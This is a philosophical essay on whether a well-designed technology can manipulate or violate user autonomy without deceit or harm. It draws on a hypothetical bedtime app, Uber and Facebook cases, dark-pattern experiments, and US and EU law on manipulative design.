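# Whether well-designed technology can violate human agency

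## The question and the terms it depends on

A question in the ethics of technology is whether a product can violate its users' agency even if it doesn't lie to them, hide the way out, or press them at weak moments to sell them something. Agency here means the capacity to form aims, choose among options and act on those choices. The question is narrower than most criticism of digital technology, which mainly concerns those abuses. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about the answer, and usually discuss it under the heading of manipulation. The dispute is older than software, and earlier versions concerned advertising. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man whom demons fill with a passion for silk shirts, then for kitchenware, then for orange squash. The philosopher Robert Arrington replied in 1982 that advertising very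 seldom manipulates anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) records both positions, and each still has defenders.

An imaginary bedtime app shows why the question is difficult. It costs a few dollars a month and sends a prompt every evening to put the phone down and go to sleep. It comes in three versions.

The deceptive app hides its cancel button and invents health warnings to keep people subscribed.

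The quiet app contains no false statement, and a user can cancel it in one tap. Over several weeks it records when each person ignores a prompt or gives in, and from then on it sends the prompt at the minute that person is most likely to give in. For one user this is just after an episode ends, and for another it is ten minutes after she stops texting her sister. The company tells nobody about the timing. Users sleep better and report in surveys that they are satisfied.

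The open app keeps the same records and times its prompts the same way, but users can read about the method on a settings page and change it or switch it off.

Nearly everyone would condemn the deceptive app. Designers call its hidden button a dark pattern, an interface feature that leads people into choices they did not intend. The open app will trouble few people. It is harder to say whether the quiet app wrongs anyone. Its users have lost no money, sleep or options, and they subscribed to get to bed earlier. Yet some of them would feel manipulated if they learned how the prompts worked. That reaction might be a sign of a real wrong, or it might only be surprise.

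### Two senses of "well-designed"

Part of the disagreement is about what "well designed" means. People call a product well designed when it works as its makers intend and benefits its users. They also use the phrase for a product that treats its users with proper respect. In this second sense, a product that violated its users' agency would count as badly designed, so the answer to the question would be no by definition.

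Some recent AI ethics frameworks build respect into the standard in this way. *EEFA* (2026) evaluates AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Its "autonomy preservation" dimension covers whether an agent keeps to its assigned scope, seeks confirmation, supports intervention by the user and escalates decisions when it should. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) sets requirements for organisations, which include preventing techniques that steer users through deception, coercion or exploitation, and informing users when a system's outputs are meant to influence their decisions. These requirements are reasonable, but they do not settle the philosophical question. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* also requires each organisation to write its own criteria for telling legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation. The makers of the quiet app would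 need to know whether their timing was legitimate before they could assess themselves on it.

From here on, "well-designed" therefore has the thinner sense of a system that works as intended and serves its users by the usual measures, without deceiving them, blocking their options or preying on their weaknesses against their interest. The phrase "against their interest" matters because the quiet app does act on a moment of weakness, when a tired person stops resisting, but it does so to help that person get the sleep they signed up for. The definition leaves open how much this good purpose matters morally. People who think it makes no difference will object to the app for much the same reason as they would to a predatory one, while people who think it makes all the difference will have no objection.

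### Agency and autonomy

On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception, to have agency is to be able to act intentionally, which usually means acting for reasons. A single act can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In a well-known example, someone intentionally turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Similarly, the quiet app's user intends to go to bed, but she doesn't intend to go at the minute when a model predicted that her resistance would fail, even though she does. Her agency is intact by this minimal test, since she has an aim and acts on it.

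Autonomy requires more than agency. It means governing one's own life by motives and reasons that one can understand and endorse as one's own. Accounts of it differ a good deal, but most include two families of conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003). Competence conditions require that a person can think rationally, control herself and weigh her choices without systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions usually require that, on reflection, she endorses her ends and reasons as her own.

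Neither condition requires a person to examine every step she takes. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) think it is enough that, if she reflected on an action, she could roughly explain the reasons she acted on and endorse them. The quiet app's user could say that she went to bed at 10:50 because she was tired, had an early start and got a reminder from the app. These reasons are true, and she endorses them. But she does not know why the reminder came at 10:50 rather than 10:30, so she would leave that out. Much of the dispute is about whether this gap undermines her account, or whether the reminder's timing is just one of the many background causes that nobody can list.

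A charge against the quiet app would have to concern the user's local autonomy, which here means her ability to govern one evening decision and how she reaches it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates local autonomy with addicted smokers, who are autonomous people in general but, on some views, cannot govern their smoking. The app does not threaten the user's basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible adult who can speak for herself. It also leaves her free, since the encyclopedia distinguishes freedom from autonomy as a matter of whether anything prevents a person from acting, and nothing prevents her from staying up until three. Any complaint she has is about how she came to want to stop.

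Many later writers use a phrase from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that "an autonomous person is part author of his own life". Susser and colleagues stress the word "part". They argue that nobody chooses without having been influenced, and that people are autonomous when they treat their own reasons as authoritative while knowing that others helped to shape them. It follows that influence alone, such as that of parents, friends and alarm clocks on bedtimes, does not show a loss of autonomy.

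Raz also held that part authorship requires the mental capacities for it, an adequate range of options, and independence, by which he meant freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. In his view, independence does not reduce to the other two. Penner, in *Taking Raz Seriously*, quotes him describing it as designating "one of the proper relations between people", and *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* describes his account as deeply relational. The quiet app's users keep their capacities and all their options, so on Raz's account only their independence can be in doubt. A complaint about their independence concerns how the company relates to them, so it is possible even if everything has gone well and nothing is missing from their lives. It is also hard to establish, because no record of sleep or satisfaction could confirm it.

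Satisfaction is weak evidence of autonomy. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on how people interact with computers, distinguishes material autonomy, which is real authority over decisions and the practical capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, the sense of being free. A person can have one without the other. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposed framework for governing humanlike AI, describes a user who has gradually handed her judgement over to a system and is entirely content. In *Autonomy and Options*, the philosopher Wall imagines someone who has almost no options but happens to have just the life she would have picked. She does not control that life, and Wall concludes that people can be satisfied with their lives without living on their own terms. Most contented users presumably do have autonomy, but their contentment is not enough to show it.

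### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

To separate the ways of influencing a decision, Susser and colleagues describe the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can give them an argument: shoppers stay out later on long summer days, so anyone who works late will probably earn more commission. Or she can offer overtime pay. The argument changes how the staff understand their options, and the pay changes the options themselves, but both count as persuasion, because she acts openly and leaves the choice to them. Some may decide that their evenings are worth more than the money. (This is a narrow use of the word. In ordinary speech a gunman "persuades" people too.)

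If persuasion fails, the manager can threaten to fire employees who go home on time or, in the extreme case, hold a gun to their heads. This is coercion, influence that removes every acceptable option but one. Which options are acceptable depends partly on circumstances. A threat of dismissal may coerce someone with no other prospects but barely trouble a colleague who has another job waiting. A coerced person loses her choice but still understands what is happening to her, and she can explain afterwards that she had no acceptable alternative.

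Manipulation leaves a person's options in place but interferes with how they choose among them. A manager who threatens dismissals she has no authority to carry out manipulates her staff by deceiving them. But manipulation need not involve a falsehood. She might instead keep a private note of when each employee's rent is due, and that week politely ask them to work extra shifts at a genuine overtime rate. Everything she says is true and anyone may refuse, yet it is not clear that she is only persuading them.

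Susser and colleagues consider a similar case, in which Uber sent messages to drivers who were trying to log off, telling them, for instance, that they were $10 away from making $330. Susser and colleagues judge that these messages were not manipulative, since the pressure was neither hidden nor very targeted, but they would worry about manipulation if the company secretly timed the messages to the drivers' bills. The quiet app resembles this imagined version, because it uses private knowledge of when a person will yield and sends a true message at that moment. The two differ in whose interest the message serves, since the app's makers do not profit from tired subscribers as Uber does from tired drivers.

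Writers disagree about whether manipulation is a matter of concealment, bad reasons or pressure. A workable starting definition is influence that is neither persuasion nor coercion and that seems to interfere with how a person decides. The second condition is necessary because much harmless influence is also neither persuasion nor coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of dressing well for a job interview and showing graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking to people who already know the facts.

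AI researchers also disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, in contrast to honest and rational argument. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says that current frameworks do not reliably distinguish helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation when AI agents exert the influence.

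### Influence, manipulation and wrong

The bedtime apps are small examples of what Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, call Automated Influence, the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and to deliver targeted interventions that shape their behaviour. Search results, recommendations and behavioural advertising are also examples. Automated Influence can serve the user's ends or somebody else's, and it typically serves both, as when a service gives people something useful and earns money from their attention. Benn and Lazar grant that the practice has a benign side, because the internet is effectively infinite and people would be lost in it without some automated guidance.

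Critics of such systems often run together three claims: that a system influences people, that its influence is manipulative, and that it wrongs them.

Whether the quiet app influences anyone is a factual question. Benn and Lazar treat influence as an attempt to raise the probability that a person will do some particular thing, so a test would compare the app's timed prompts with prompts sent at random. Better sleep alone would be weak evidence of influence, because people who buy a sleep app have often just resolved to sleep more. Whether the app manipulates anyone also depends on its effects. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that an attempt manipulates you only if it affects your decision, just as a lie deceives you only if you believe it. Because such effects are hard to trace, they prefer to speak of manipulative practices, which are strategies that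 a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

We could prove that the timing works without knowing whether it is manipulative, or whether being manipulative would make it wrong. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss whether the word "manipulative" already contains a moral judgement, as "kindness" contains praise. Much ordinary usage suggests that it does. But in an example they report from the philosopher Allen Wood, a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having guards throw him out, and we might well applaud the politician. Wood's other argument seems stronger. People cite manipulation to explain what is wrong with, say, social media, and this explanation would be circular if "manipulative" simply meant "wrongly influencing". It is safer to use the word for a kind of influence and to argue separately about whether that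 influence is wrong.

That separate argument has to account for cases in which manipulation looks justified. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an interrogator manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Many philosophers conclude that manipulation is wrong only pro tanto, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Others think that in some settings there is no moral reason against it.

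Persuasion with good ends, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means, according to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whom Susser and colleagues quote, nevertheless sees the combination of influence and "divergent interests" as the warning sign. By that test the quiet app seems to raise little concern, since the company and the user both want the user to sleep.

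How far the app's benefit can excuse it depends on why autonomy matters. Wall treats autonomy as one ingredient of a good life among several. If that is right, better sleep may well outweigh a small loss of autonomy. But Wall notes that many people think autonomy demands respect whether or not it serves a person's interests. For example, a doctor must honour a patient's autonomous refusal of life-saving treatment even when the treatment would plainly be best for her. On this view, good results cannot justify violating someone's autonomy. A critic of the quiet app would still have to show that it overrides a decision of its users, who, unlike the patient, asked for the help.

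## What objections to abusive design explain, and where they stop

Benn and Lazar describe online influence with a simple model in which what people do depends, at a minimum, on what they believe, what they want and which options they have. The model also helps explain how abusive design works. One subscriber to the deceptive bedtime app can serve as an example, if we add a few more tricks to the app.

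A sign-up page shows a clock counting down the last nine minutes of a half-price offer, but the offer never ends and the clock restarts for each visitor. This false urgency misleads a visitor about her option to come back tomorrow, so she skips the comparison she would otherwise have made.

A customer types in her email address, usual bedtime and card details before the last screen adds a $4 set-up fee. Every figure on the screen may be accurate, but the hidden cost works through its timing. If the first page had shown the full price, she could have compared it with a rival's. By the last page she has already spent ten minutes, and starting again elsewhere would take ten more.

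A month later she wants to cancel her subscription. The cancel button is three menus down and leads to a page of health warnings, then a discount offer, then a telephone number that nobody answers at weekends. She knows what she wants, but cancelling takes so much effort that some subscribers give up, and even those who persist may pay for another month first.

The app also offers her an upgrade at one in the morning after three bad nights, because it has recorded that she buys things when she is exhausted. Suppose the offer is accurate, the full price is shown and the button to decline is large. She has the same options and information she would have had at noon, but she is less able to weigh them.

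A designer can fix the clock by making it accurate, the fee by putting the price on the first page, and the cancel button by placing it where people look for it. It is less clear how to fix the timing. The company could stop using the records, or keep using them but offer only things that are good for her, as the quiet app does.

### Prompts at weak moments: Facebook and Uber

Susser and colleagues recount a May 2017 report in an Australian newspaper about a leaked Facebook strategy document. The newspaper said Facebook could tell in real time, from posts, pictures and other activity, when young people felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless", and that advertisers could use the platform to reach users as young as fourteen at such moments. Facebook called the report misleading. It said the analysis helped marketers understand how people express themselves on the site and was not intended for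 targeting advertisements.

The story is therefore evidence that the company was able to aim advertisements at unhappy children, but it does not establish that anyone ever did. Susser and colleagues point out that Facebook did not deny that its insights could serve this purpose, which left many people wondering whether company policy was the only safeguard. That worry is about power, because a teenager whom nobody targets still depends on a policy that she had no part in making and that the company can change. Political philosophers call this dependence domination, which means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it.

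If the targeting did happen, we hardly need a theory of agency to condemn it, since it would mean selling things to distressed children. Benn and Lazar mention advertisements tailored to users' depression as an extreme case that might be unacceptably manipulative. But suppose the platform made the same inference and showed the fourteen-year-old the number of a free counselling line. Most people would think much better of this, and some would think the company had a duty to do it. Others might still feel uneasy about a company that follows a child's moods so closely, and exploitation could not explain their unease, because nobody is selling her anything.

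The evidence in the Uber case is firmer, because researchers and journalists collected the messages themselves. In April 2017 Noam Scheiber reported in the *New York Times* on Uber's use of behavioural science to keep drivers on the road. His report was based on interviews with several dozen current and former Uber officials, drivers and social scientists. Uber insists that its drivers are independent contractors, so it cannot order them to stay at work. Drivers benefit when fares surge because riders are many and drivers are few, while Uber does best with short waits and low prices. A message that demand is very high nearby attracts drivers to a surge that will shrink as they arrive.

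Susser and colleagues describe several of Uber's techniques, which are open to different objections. The app's maps of busy areas mixed current demand with predicted demand, so drivers chased rewards that might not exist. Ryan Calo and Alex Rosenblat, whom they cite, liken this to a bait and switch. It is close to deception, and a more accurate map would fix it. The app also lined up the next ride before the current one ended, much as a streaming service lines up the next episode, so drivers kept working unless they decided to stop. When drivers tried to log off, the app showed some of them that they were just short of a round figure in earnings.

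That last message need not contain anything false, and a driver who wanted to go home could still do so. But $330 was an arbitrary target. It mattered to the driver only because he was $10 away from it, and people dislike stopping just short of a goal. Even if Uber corrected its maps and the drivers who stayed on were glad of the extra fare, one could still complain that the company chose the figure because it would keep him driving, not because it gave him a good reason to drive. Susser and colleagues, as noted earlier, do not think this is enough to make the message manipulative.

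### Experiments on mild and aggressive dark patterns

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) provided the first public evidence of how well such designs work. They recruited just under 2,000 American adults, a sample resembling the national population, for what looked like a survey about privacy. Near the end, a screen offered each person an identity-theft protection plan, free for six months and then for a monthly fee. Respondents believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and told everyone the truth afterwards, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

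Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly assigned respondents to three versions of the offer. The control group saw plain accept and decline buttons. The mild version replaced these with "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". People who chose "Other options" could refuse only by declaring that they did not want to protect their data or credit history, and then had to pick a reason. The aggressive version began the same way, but people who kept refusing had to go through pages about identity theft, with a timer that held them on each page, and then answer a confusingly worded final question.

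In the control group 11.3% accepted the plan, compared with 25.8% in the mild group and 41.9% in the aggressive group. (According to the law school's account, aggressive designs more than quadrupled sign-ups, but these figures give a ratio of about 3.7.) The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version did not produce a comparable backlash. So the mild design gained 14.5 percentage points over the plain buttons, nearly half of what the aggressive design gained, with little or no loss of goodwill. Less educated respondents were also more susceptible to the mild design than well-educated ones.

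A second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, tested the techniques separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people were choosing worked moderately well, while messages telling people to act now did not increase acceptance. In both experiments, a higher price made no real difference to whether people who faced dark patterns accepted.

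Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found something similar outside a survey when they gave internet users a browser extension that randomly varied the design of cookie banners, the notices websites use to ask permission to collect data. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without a dark pattern. Hiding the other choices behind one extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual changes had smaller ones.

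These results matter because people often treat users' anger as a check on bad design, and a design that annoys nobody gives users little motivation to protect themselves. This weakens the argument, which *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* attributes to sceptics of regulation, that motivated consumers can and will protect themselves. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer mild pressure, because aggressive pressure drives customers away. A company that measured only satisfaction could conclude that its mild design was harmless, even if more than half of the people who accepted would have refused a plain offer.

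The mild condition was not a test of well-designed technology, though. It slowed down refusals, made people refuse in embarrassing words, and sold what Luguri and Strahilevitz call a dubious service. The most powerful techniques in their second experiment were ones that the definition of "well-designed" already excludes. The experiments were not designed to measure how much influence a system would have without those techniques, so that question remains open.

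The mild group may also not have been angry because the design put little pressure on them. About three quarters of them refused the plan. To tell whether people were calm because they had no reason to complain or because they had not noticed one, researchers could show those who accepted the plan how the design had affected acceptance, then ask whether they still approved of their choice.

### Exploitation

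Benn and Lazar define exploitation as intentionally taking advantage of a significant difference in knowledge, power or resources in an apparently voluntary agreement. The exploiter offers terms that the other party accepts, but would never have accepted if the two had been on a more equal footing. The difference must also affect the bargain, so Google does not exploit an engineer who has good offers elsewhere, even though it is much more powerful than any engineer it hires.

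Users of free online services hand over records of their behaviour without knowing what companies can do with them, so these services might seem to fit this definition. Benn and Lazar concede that many companies have got data by plain deception. Setting those cases aside, they doubt that an ordinary user who trades data for a free service has a strong complaint. The data come from her use of a system that somebody else built, so she and the company both have some claim to them.

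The split could still be unfair. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each own one piece of a priceless jigsaw. Every piece exists in many copies, and assembling the puzzle takes enormous investment and skill. A collector who buys a full set without explaining what it is worth does not obviously exploit any of the sellers, since a single piece is worth almost nothing. Benn and Lazar contrast this with an art collector who exploits the owner of a masterpiece by buying it for very little when the owner has no idea what it is. In return for her piece, the user gets a service that even people with little money can afford.

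This seems right about data that companies use to build predictive models. It is less convincing when a company uses a person's data to target that same person. Other people's records may help to predict when the bedtime app's subscriber will be too tired to refuse an upgrade, but the app also needs data about her nights. Though almost worthless to the wider market, her record is quite valuable to a company that wants to sell her something at one in the morning. If she would have refused the upgrade had she known why the offer came at that hour, the sale comes close to meeting Benn and Lazar's own definition.

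The quiet app does not meet this condition. The company knows much more than its users do, but this does not seem to explain why they accept the terms, since users of the open app know about the timing and accept the same terms.

Benn and Lazar think the objection is stronger when it concerns users as a group. People's combined data produce wealth, knowledge and power that no individual's data could, and technology companies control most of these gains because users cannot coordinate to demand a larger share. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, executives at Apple and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health in the use of location data, and elected governments had to accept the companies' terms. Benn and Lazar argue that political communities are entitled to decide how to divide the gains. This complaint would apply even to a company whose products were all pleasant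 and honest, so changing an interface would not resolve it.

### What the law forbids

The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids "abusive" practices in consumer finance. A practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of her lack of understanding of the product's material risks, costs or conditions, her inability to protect her own interests, or her reasonable reliance on the company to act in her interests. The definition requires neither a false statement nor proof of injury. Congress presumably left injury out deliberately, because the Act's separate category of "unfair" practices does require actual or likely substantial injury.

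Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. A design can therefore break the rule without deceiving anyone, and the article does not mention harm. But it applies only to online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, and exempts practices that the EU's older consumer and data-protection laws already cover, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains.

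Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the most demanding of the three because all its conditions must be met. It prohibits an AI system only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to make a decision she would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

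| Provision | Must there be deception? | Must choice be impaired? | Must there be harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, "abusive" practices | No | Not always: abuse of reasonable reliance is enough | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | Yes, through deception, manipulation or another distortion | No |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | Yes, appreciably | Yes, significant harm, actual or likely |

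The quiet app would probably be safe under all three. It is not a financial product or an online platform, and it does not significantly harm its users. If a bank used the same timing to prompt customers to move money into savings, the Dodd-Frank Act would apply. But it would be hard to argue that the bank took unreasonable advantage of customers' inability to protect their interests when the transfers served those interests.

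Article 25 is compatible both with the view that manipulation can be wrong without harm and with the view that it can't. People who hold the first view might see support in the article, but legislators often forbid harmless acts because harm is difficult to prove case by case, as with speed limits on empty roads.

### Settlements, trials and proposals up to late 2026

The largest recent US case concerned hidden terms and obstruction. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims about its Prime subscription. The Commission had accused Amazon of enrolling people without their clear consent and making it hard to leave. Its complaint described a cancellation process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, which Amazon called "Iliad" internally. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing, but it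 agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Only subscribers who had used no more than three Prime benefits in a year qualified for automatic refunds, so a customer who had joined through the same screens but used Prime constantly did not.

The trials over social media come closer to the question of well-designed technology, because an absorbing feed may be working as intended. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case about addictive design, brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to the companies' platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that campaigners celebrated this verdict and another in New Mexico the day before. In June the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*,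 and Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

The Los Angeles verdict shows that a company can be liable for a design that neither deceives users nor locks them in. But MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) makes clear that the companies were liable for harm to the young woman's health. A user who had spent as many hours on the same feed without being harmed would have had no such case.

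A policy brief from the DSA Observatory argued in May 2026 that the scope and enforcement of the Digital Services Act were too weak to prevent harmful design. The brief traced such design to business models that depend on users' engagement. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, its Article 10 resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act but would cover every trader with an online interface. The proposal would also ban specific dark patterns outright, such as false claims that a product has almost sold out (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text before it becomes law.

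The proposal would treat continuing to use a service as a transactional decision, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. That could help regulators act against designs that take people's time rather than their money. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*.

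The proposal also includes an off switch for addictive features, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for a digital-rights organisation, objects that the proposal as a whole leaves too much of the work to users. An off switch makes a service more like the open bedtime app, but only for people who find and use it.

The proposal is weaker on prompts timed to vulnerable moments. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The rule in the published text is narrower, covering advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data, such as health data. An advertisement timed to an adult's boredom might escape that rule. It would then be unlawful only under a broader provision, such as Article 10's ban on interfaces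 likely to manipulate consumers, and a court applying that ban would have to decide what manipulation is.

### Subtracting deceit, obstruction and harm

*What Makes a Dark Pattern… Dark?* (2021) reviewed 20 papers along with laws and regulatory materials, and found no single definition of dark patterns or shared concern about them. Some critics worry about users' welfare, others about society's, and others about autonomy. One way to find out which objections could apply to a well-designed system is to imagine removing the faults of abusive design one at a time and see which objections remain.

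A design without deceit has no false countdowns, invented health warnings or misleading maps of demand. Silence is harder to classify. The quiet app's makers never mention its timing, and consumer law sometimes treats omitting important information as misleading. If every undisclosed method counted as deceit, the quiet app would fail at this step. But that definition is too broad, since hardly any company explains how it chose the colour of its buttons. It is better to count only omissions that leave users with a false belief about what they are getting, and to treat other secrecy as a separate complaint.

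A design without obstruction would have neither Amazon's cancellation maze nor the timers in the aggressive version of the identity-theft offer. A design that did no net harm would not raise the complaints about wasted money, lost sleep and damaged health. Net harm should be measured for each person here, because a system that helped most of its users a little and ruined a few could still do good on average, but those few would have an ordinary complaint about harm.

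Several complaints survive:

- **Secrecy.** The company does not tell people how it is influencing them.
- **Selection for effect.** The company chooses a message or a moment because it works, as with the Uber driver's $330, whether or not it gives the person a good reason to act.
- **Use of personal records.** The company studies someone's past lapses to predict when she will give in.
- **Changed wants.** A system that learns from people's choices may gradually alter what they want, even if they are happy with the result.
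- **Handing over decisions.** People who ask a system to choose for them may end up governing less of their own lives.
- **Unchecked power.** The company could use what it knows against its users, as in the Facebook case, and it controls most of what their data jointly produce.

People who think something is wrong only if it involves harm, deceit or exploitation can accept that these complaints describe real features of technology. They will say that these features are risks that deserve attention because they make abuse easier, but that the features wrong nobody until the abuse happens.

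The open app makes this reply hard to dismiss. Its settings page addresses the secrecy and reduces the company's power over users, but the app still acts at moments chosen for their effect and relies on a record of each user's lapses. If few people object to the app, those two features may be harmless in themselves and objectionable only when a company hides them.

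## Influence that works because it goes unnoticed

If the quiet bedtime app wrongs its users and the open app does not, the secrecy must be to blame. A story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner gives a harmless example of how secrecy could matter. His students supposedly agreed to pay attention to him only when he took a step towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, counts this as manipulation, though nobody lied to Skinner or stood in his way. Because he didn't know about the plan, he couldn't decide whether to play along, and he ended up in the hallway without being able to say why.

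### What counts as hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as an intentionally hidden influence on another person's decision-making. People expect accidents and forgotten habits to shape their choices, but they don't expect someone to be meddling on purpose. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, and an influence aimed at one person's particular weaknesses is more worrying than one aimed at everybody, but the definition requires neither exploitation nor targeting.

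The word "hidden" needs explaining, because nobody is aware of everything that affects a decision. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped to develop the idea of nudging, asked whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets is manipulating smokers unless it also explains the psychology that makes the pictures effective. Susser and colleagues think it is not. An ordinary smoker can guess that health officials want people to stop smoking, and that the pictures appeal to fear and disgust as well as giving information. An influence is hidden when reasonable assumptions of this kind would be wrong. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the same warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

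Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, offer a more practical test. An influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. They see nothing manipulative in a nutrition label, but they think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers (perhaps justifiably), because it is trying to steer them without their noticing. That seems harsh by their own test, since a customer who wondered why she had picked the salad could easily see that it was at eye level.

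The quiet app's timing is better hidden than the salad. A user who thought about the prompts would probably assume, wrongly, that they follow the bedtime she entered, and she could not easily discover her mistake. The requirement of intention is harder to apply. The staff are manipulating users if they keep quiet on purpose, but not if they never thought the timing worth mentioning, even though users have the same experience either way.

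### Why knowing about an influence matters

Susser and colleagues argue that once a person knows somebody is trying to influence her, she can take that fact into account like any other. An Uber driver who knows that the company wants him on the road can discount the message about $330 as he would a sales pitch. A user of the open app can think, "I only feel like stopping because it caught me between episodes," and then go to bed or finish the series. Either way, the decision is hers because she has considered the company's attempt to influence her.

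The quiet app's user weighs her reasons for going to bed, but she can't take into account that the company chose the minute when these were most likely to persuade her. The company has therefore partly made a decision that she thinks she is making alone. This is how hidden influence displaces a person as the author of her decision. It can lead her towards ends she did not choose and make her act for reasons that are not authentically her own.

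Only the second charge could apply to the quiet app, since its users chose to sleep more. Susser and colleagues think that charge is enough, because manipulating someone harms the way she decides, even when it steers her towards ends she has chosen. They imagine a man whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears. He would be happy, but he might also be confused and suspicious about the cause. Someone who secretly got him to eat well and exercise would make him healthier but leave him "opaque to himself".

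This explains why secrecy might matter, but not how much of an app's effect depends on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a narrower idea from Alan Strudler, for whom it is sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events works "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Skinner's case probably fits, because a lecturer who knew about the plan would have had little reason to drift towards the door. The quiet app may not fit. If the open app gets people to bed just as well, the timing works whether or not people know about it. (An app that fell outside Strudler's description could still be manipulative for some other reason, since he does not claim to cover every case.)

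### The martini cases

Susser and colleagues defend their account with two stories about someone who loves martinis. In the first, he shouldn't drink, and his friends know it. But they would feel bad drinking without him, so they keep putting the finest martinis in front of him until he has one.

In the second story, he has different friends, who know he worries about gaining weight. They have heard that he plans to spend the evening drinking, which he agrees he shouldn't do. They share articles on Facebook and Twitter about the calories in alcohol and the link between drinking and weight gain, knowing he is likely to see them. He reads the articles, suspects nothing and decides not to drink.

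Susser and colleagues say that only the friends who shared the articles manipulated him. When his other friends tempted him, he knew what they were doing. If he couldn't resist, they coerced him, and if he could have but didn't, they persuaded him with bad reasons. Either way he made the decision himself, much as if he had noticed a perfect martini at the next table. But if he found out why the articles had appeared, he would feel manipulated, even though he had made a better decision by his own standards.

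The story about the articles is the clearest argument that a beneficial influence can still wrong someone. Its premises are that the friends hid their influence, that hidden influence takes away some of a person's authorship of his decision, and that this loss is bad for him even if the decision is good. The conclusion is fairly modest, since Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation always does some harm but accept that a benefit can outweigh it.

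The friends certainly hid something, but it was their plan. The articles were in plain view, and the drinker read and understood them.

He probably didn't lose any authorship. If we asked him why he stayed sober, he would say that martinis are fattening and he doesn't want to gain weight. He acted on that reason and endorses it, so he meets Susser and colleagues' own condition for autonomy. He was worried about his weight before his friends did anything, which counts against their claim that he would realise someone else's reasons had motivated him. If he had come across the same articles by chance, he would have reasoned the same way and made the same decision, and nobody would doubt that it was his own.

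Susser and colleagues could answer that planned articles mislead him in a way that chance ones don't. When several friends share articles about alcohol on the same afternoon, he may think that each of them has become worried about drinking, and take the danger more seriously than he would after reading one article. That would be a real defect in his thinking, which he could correct only by learning of the plan, but it would also bring the case close to deceit. If one friend shared one accurate article, the friend would create no false impression and would only leave a purpose unmentioned, which some people would call tact.

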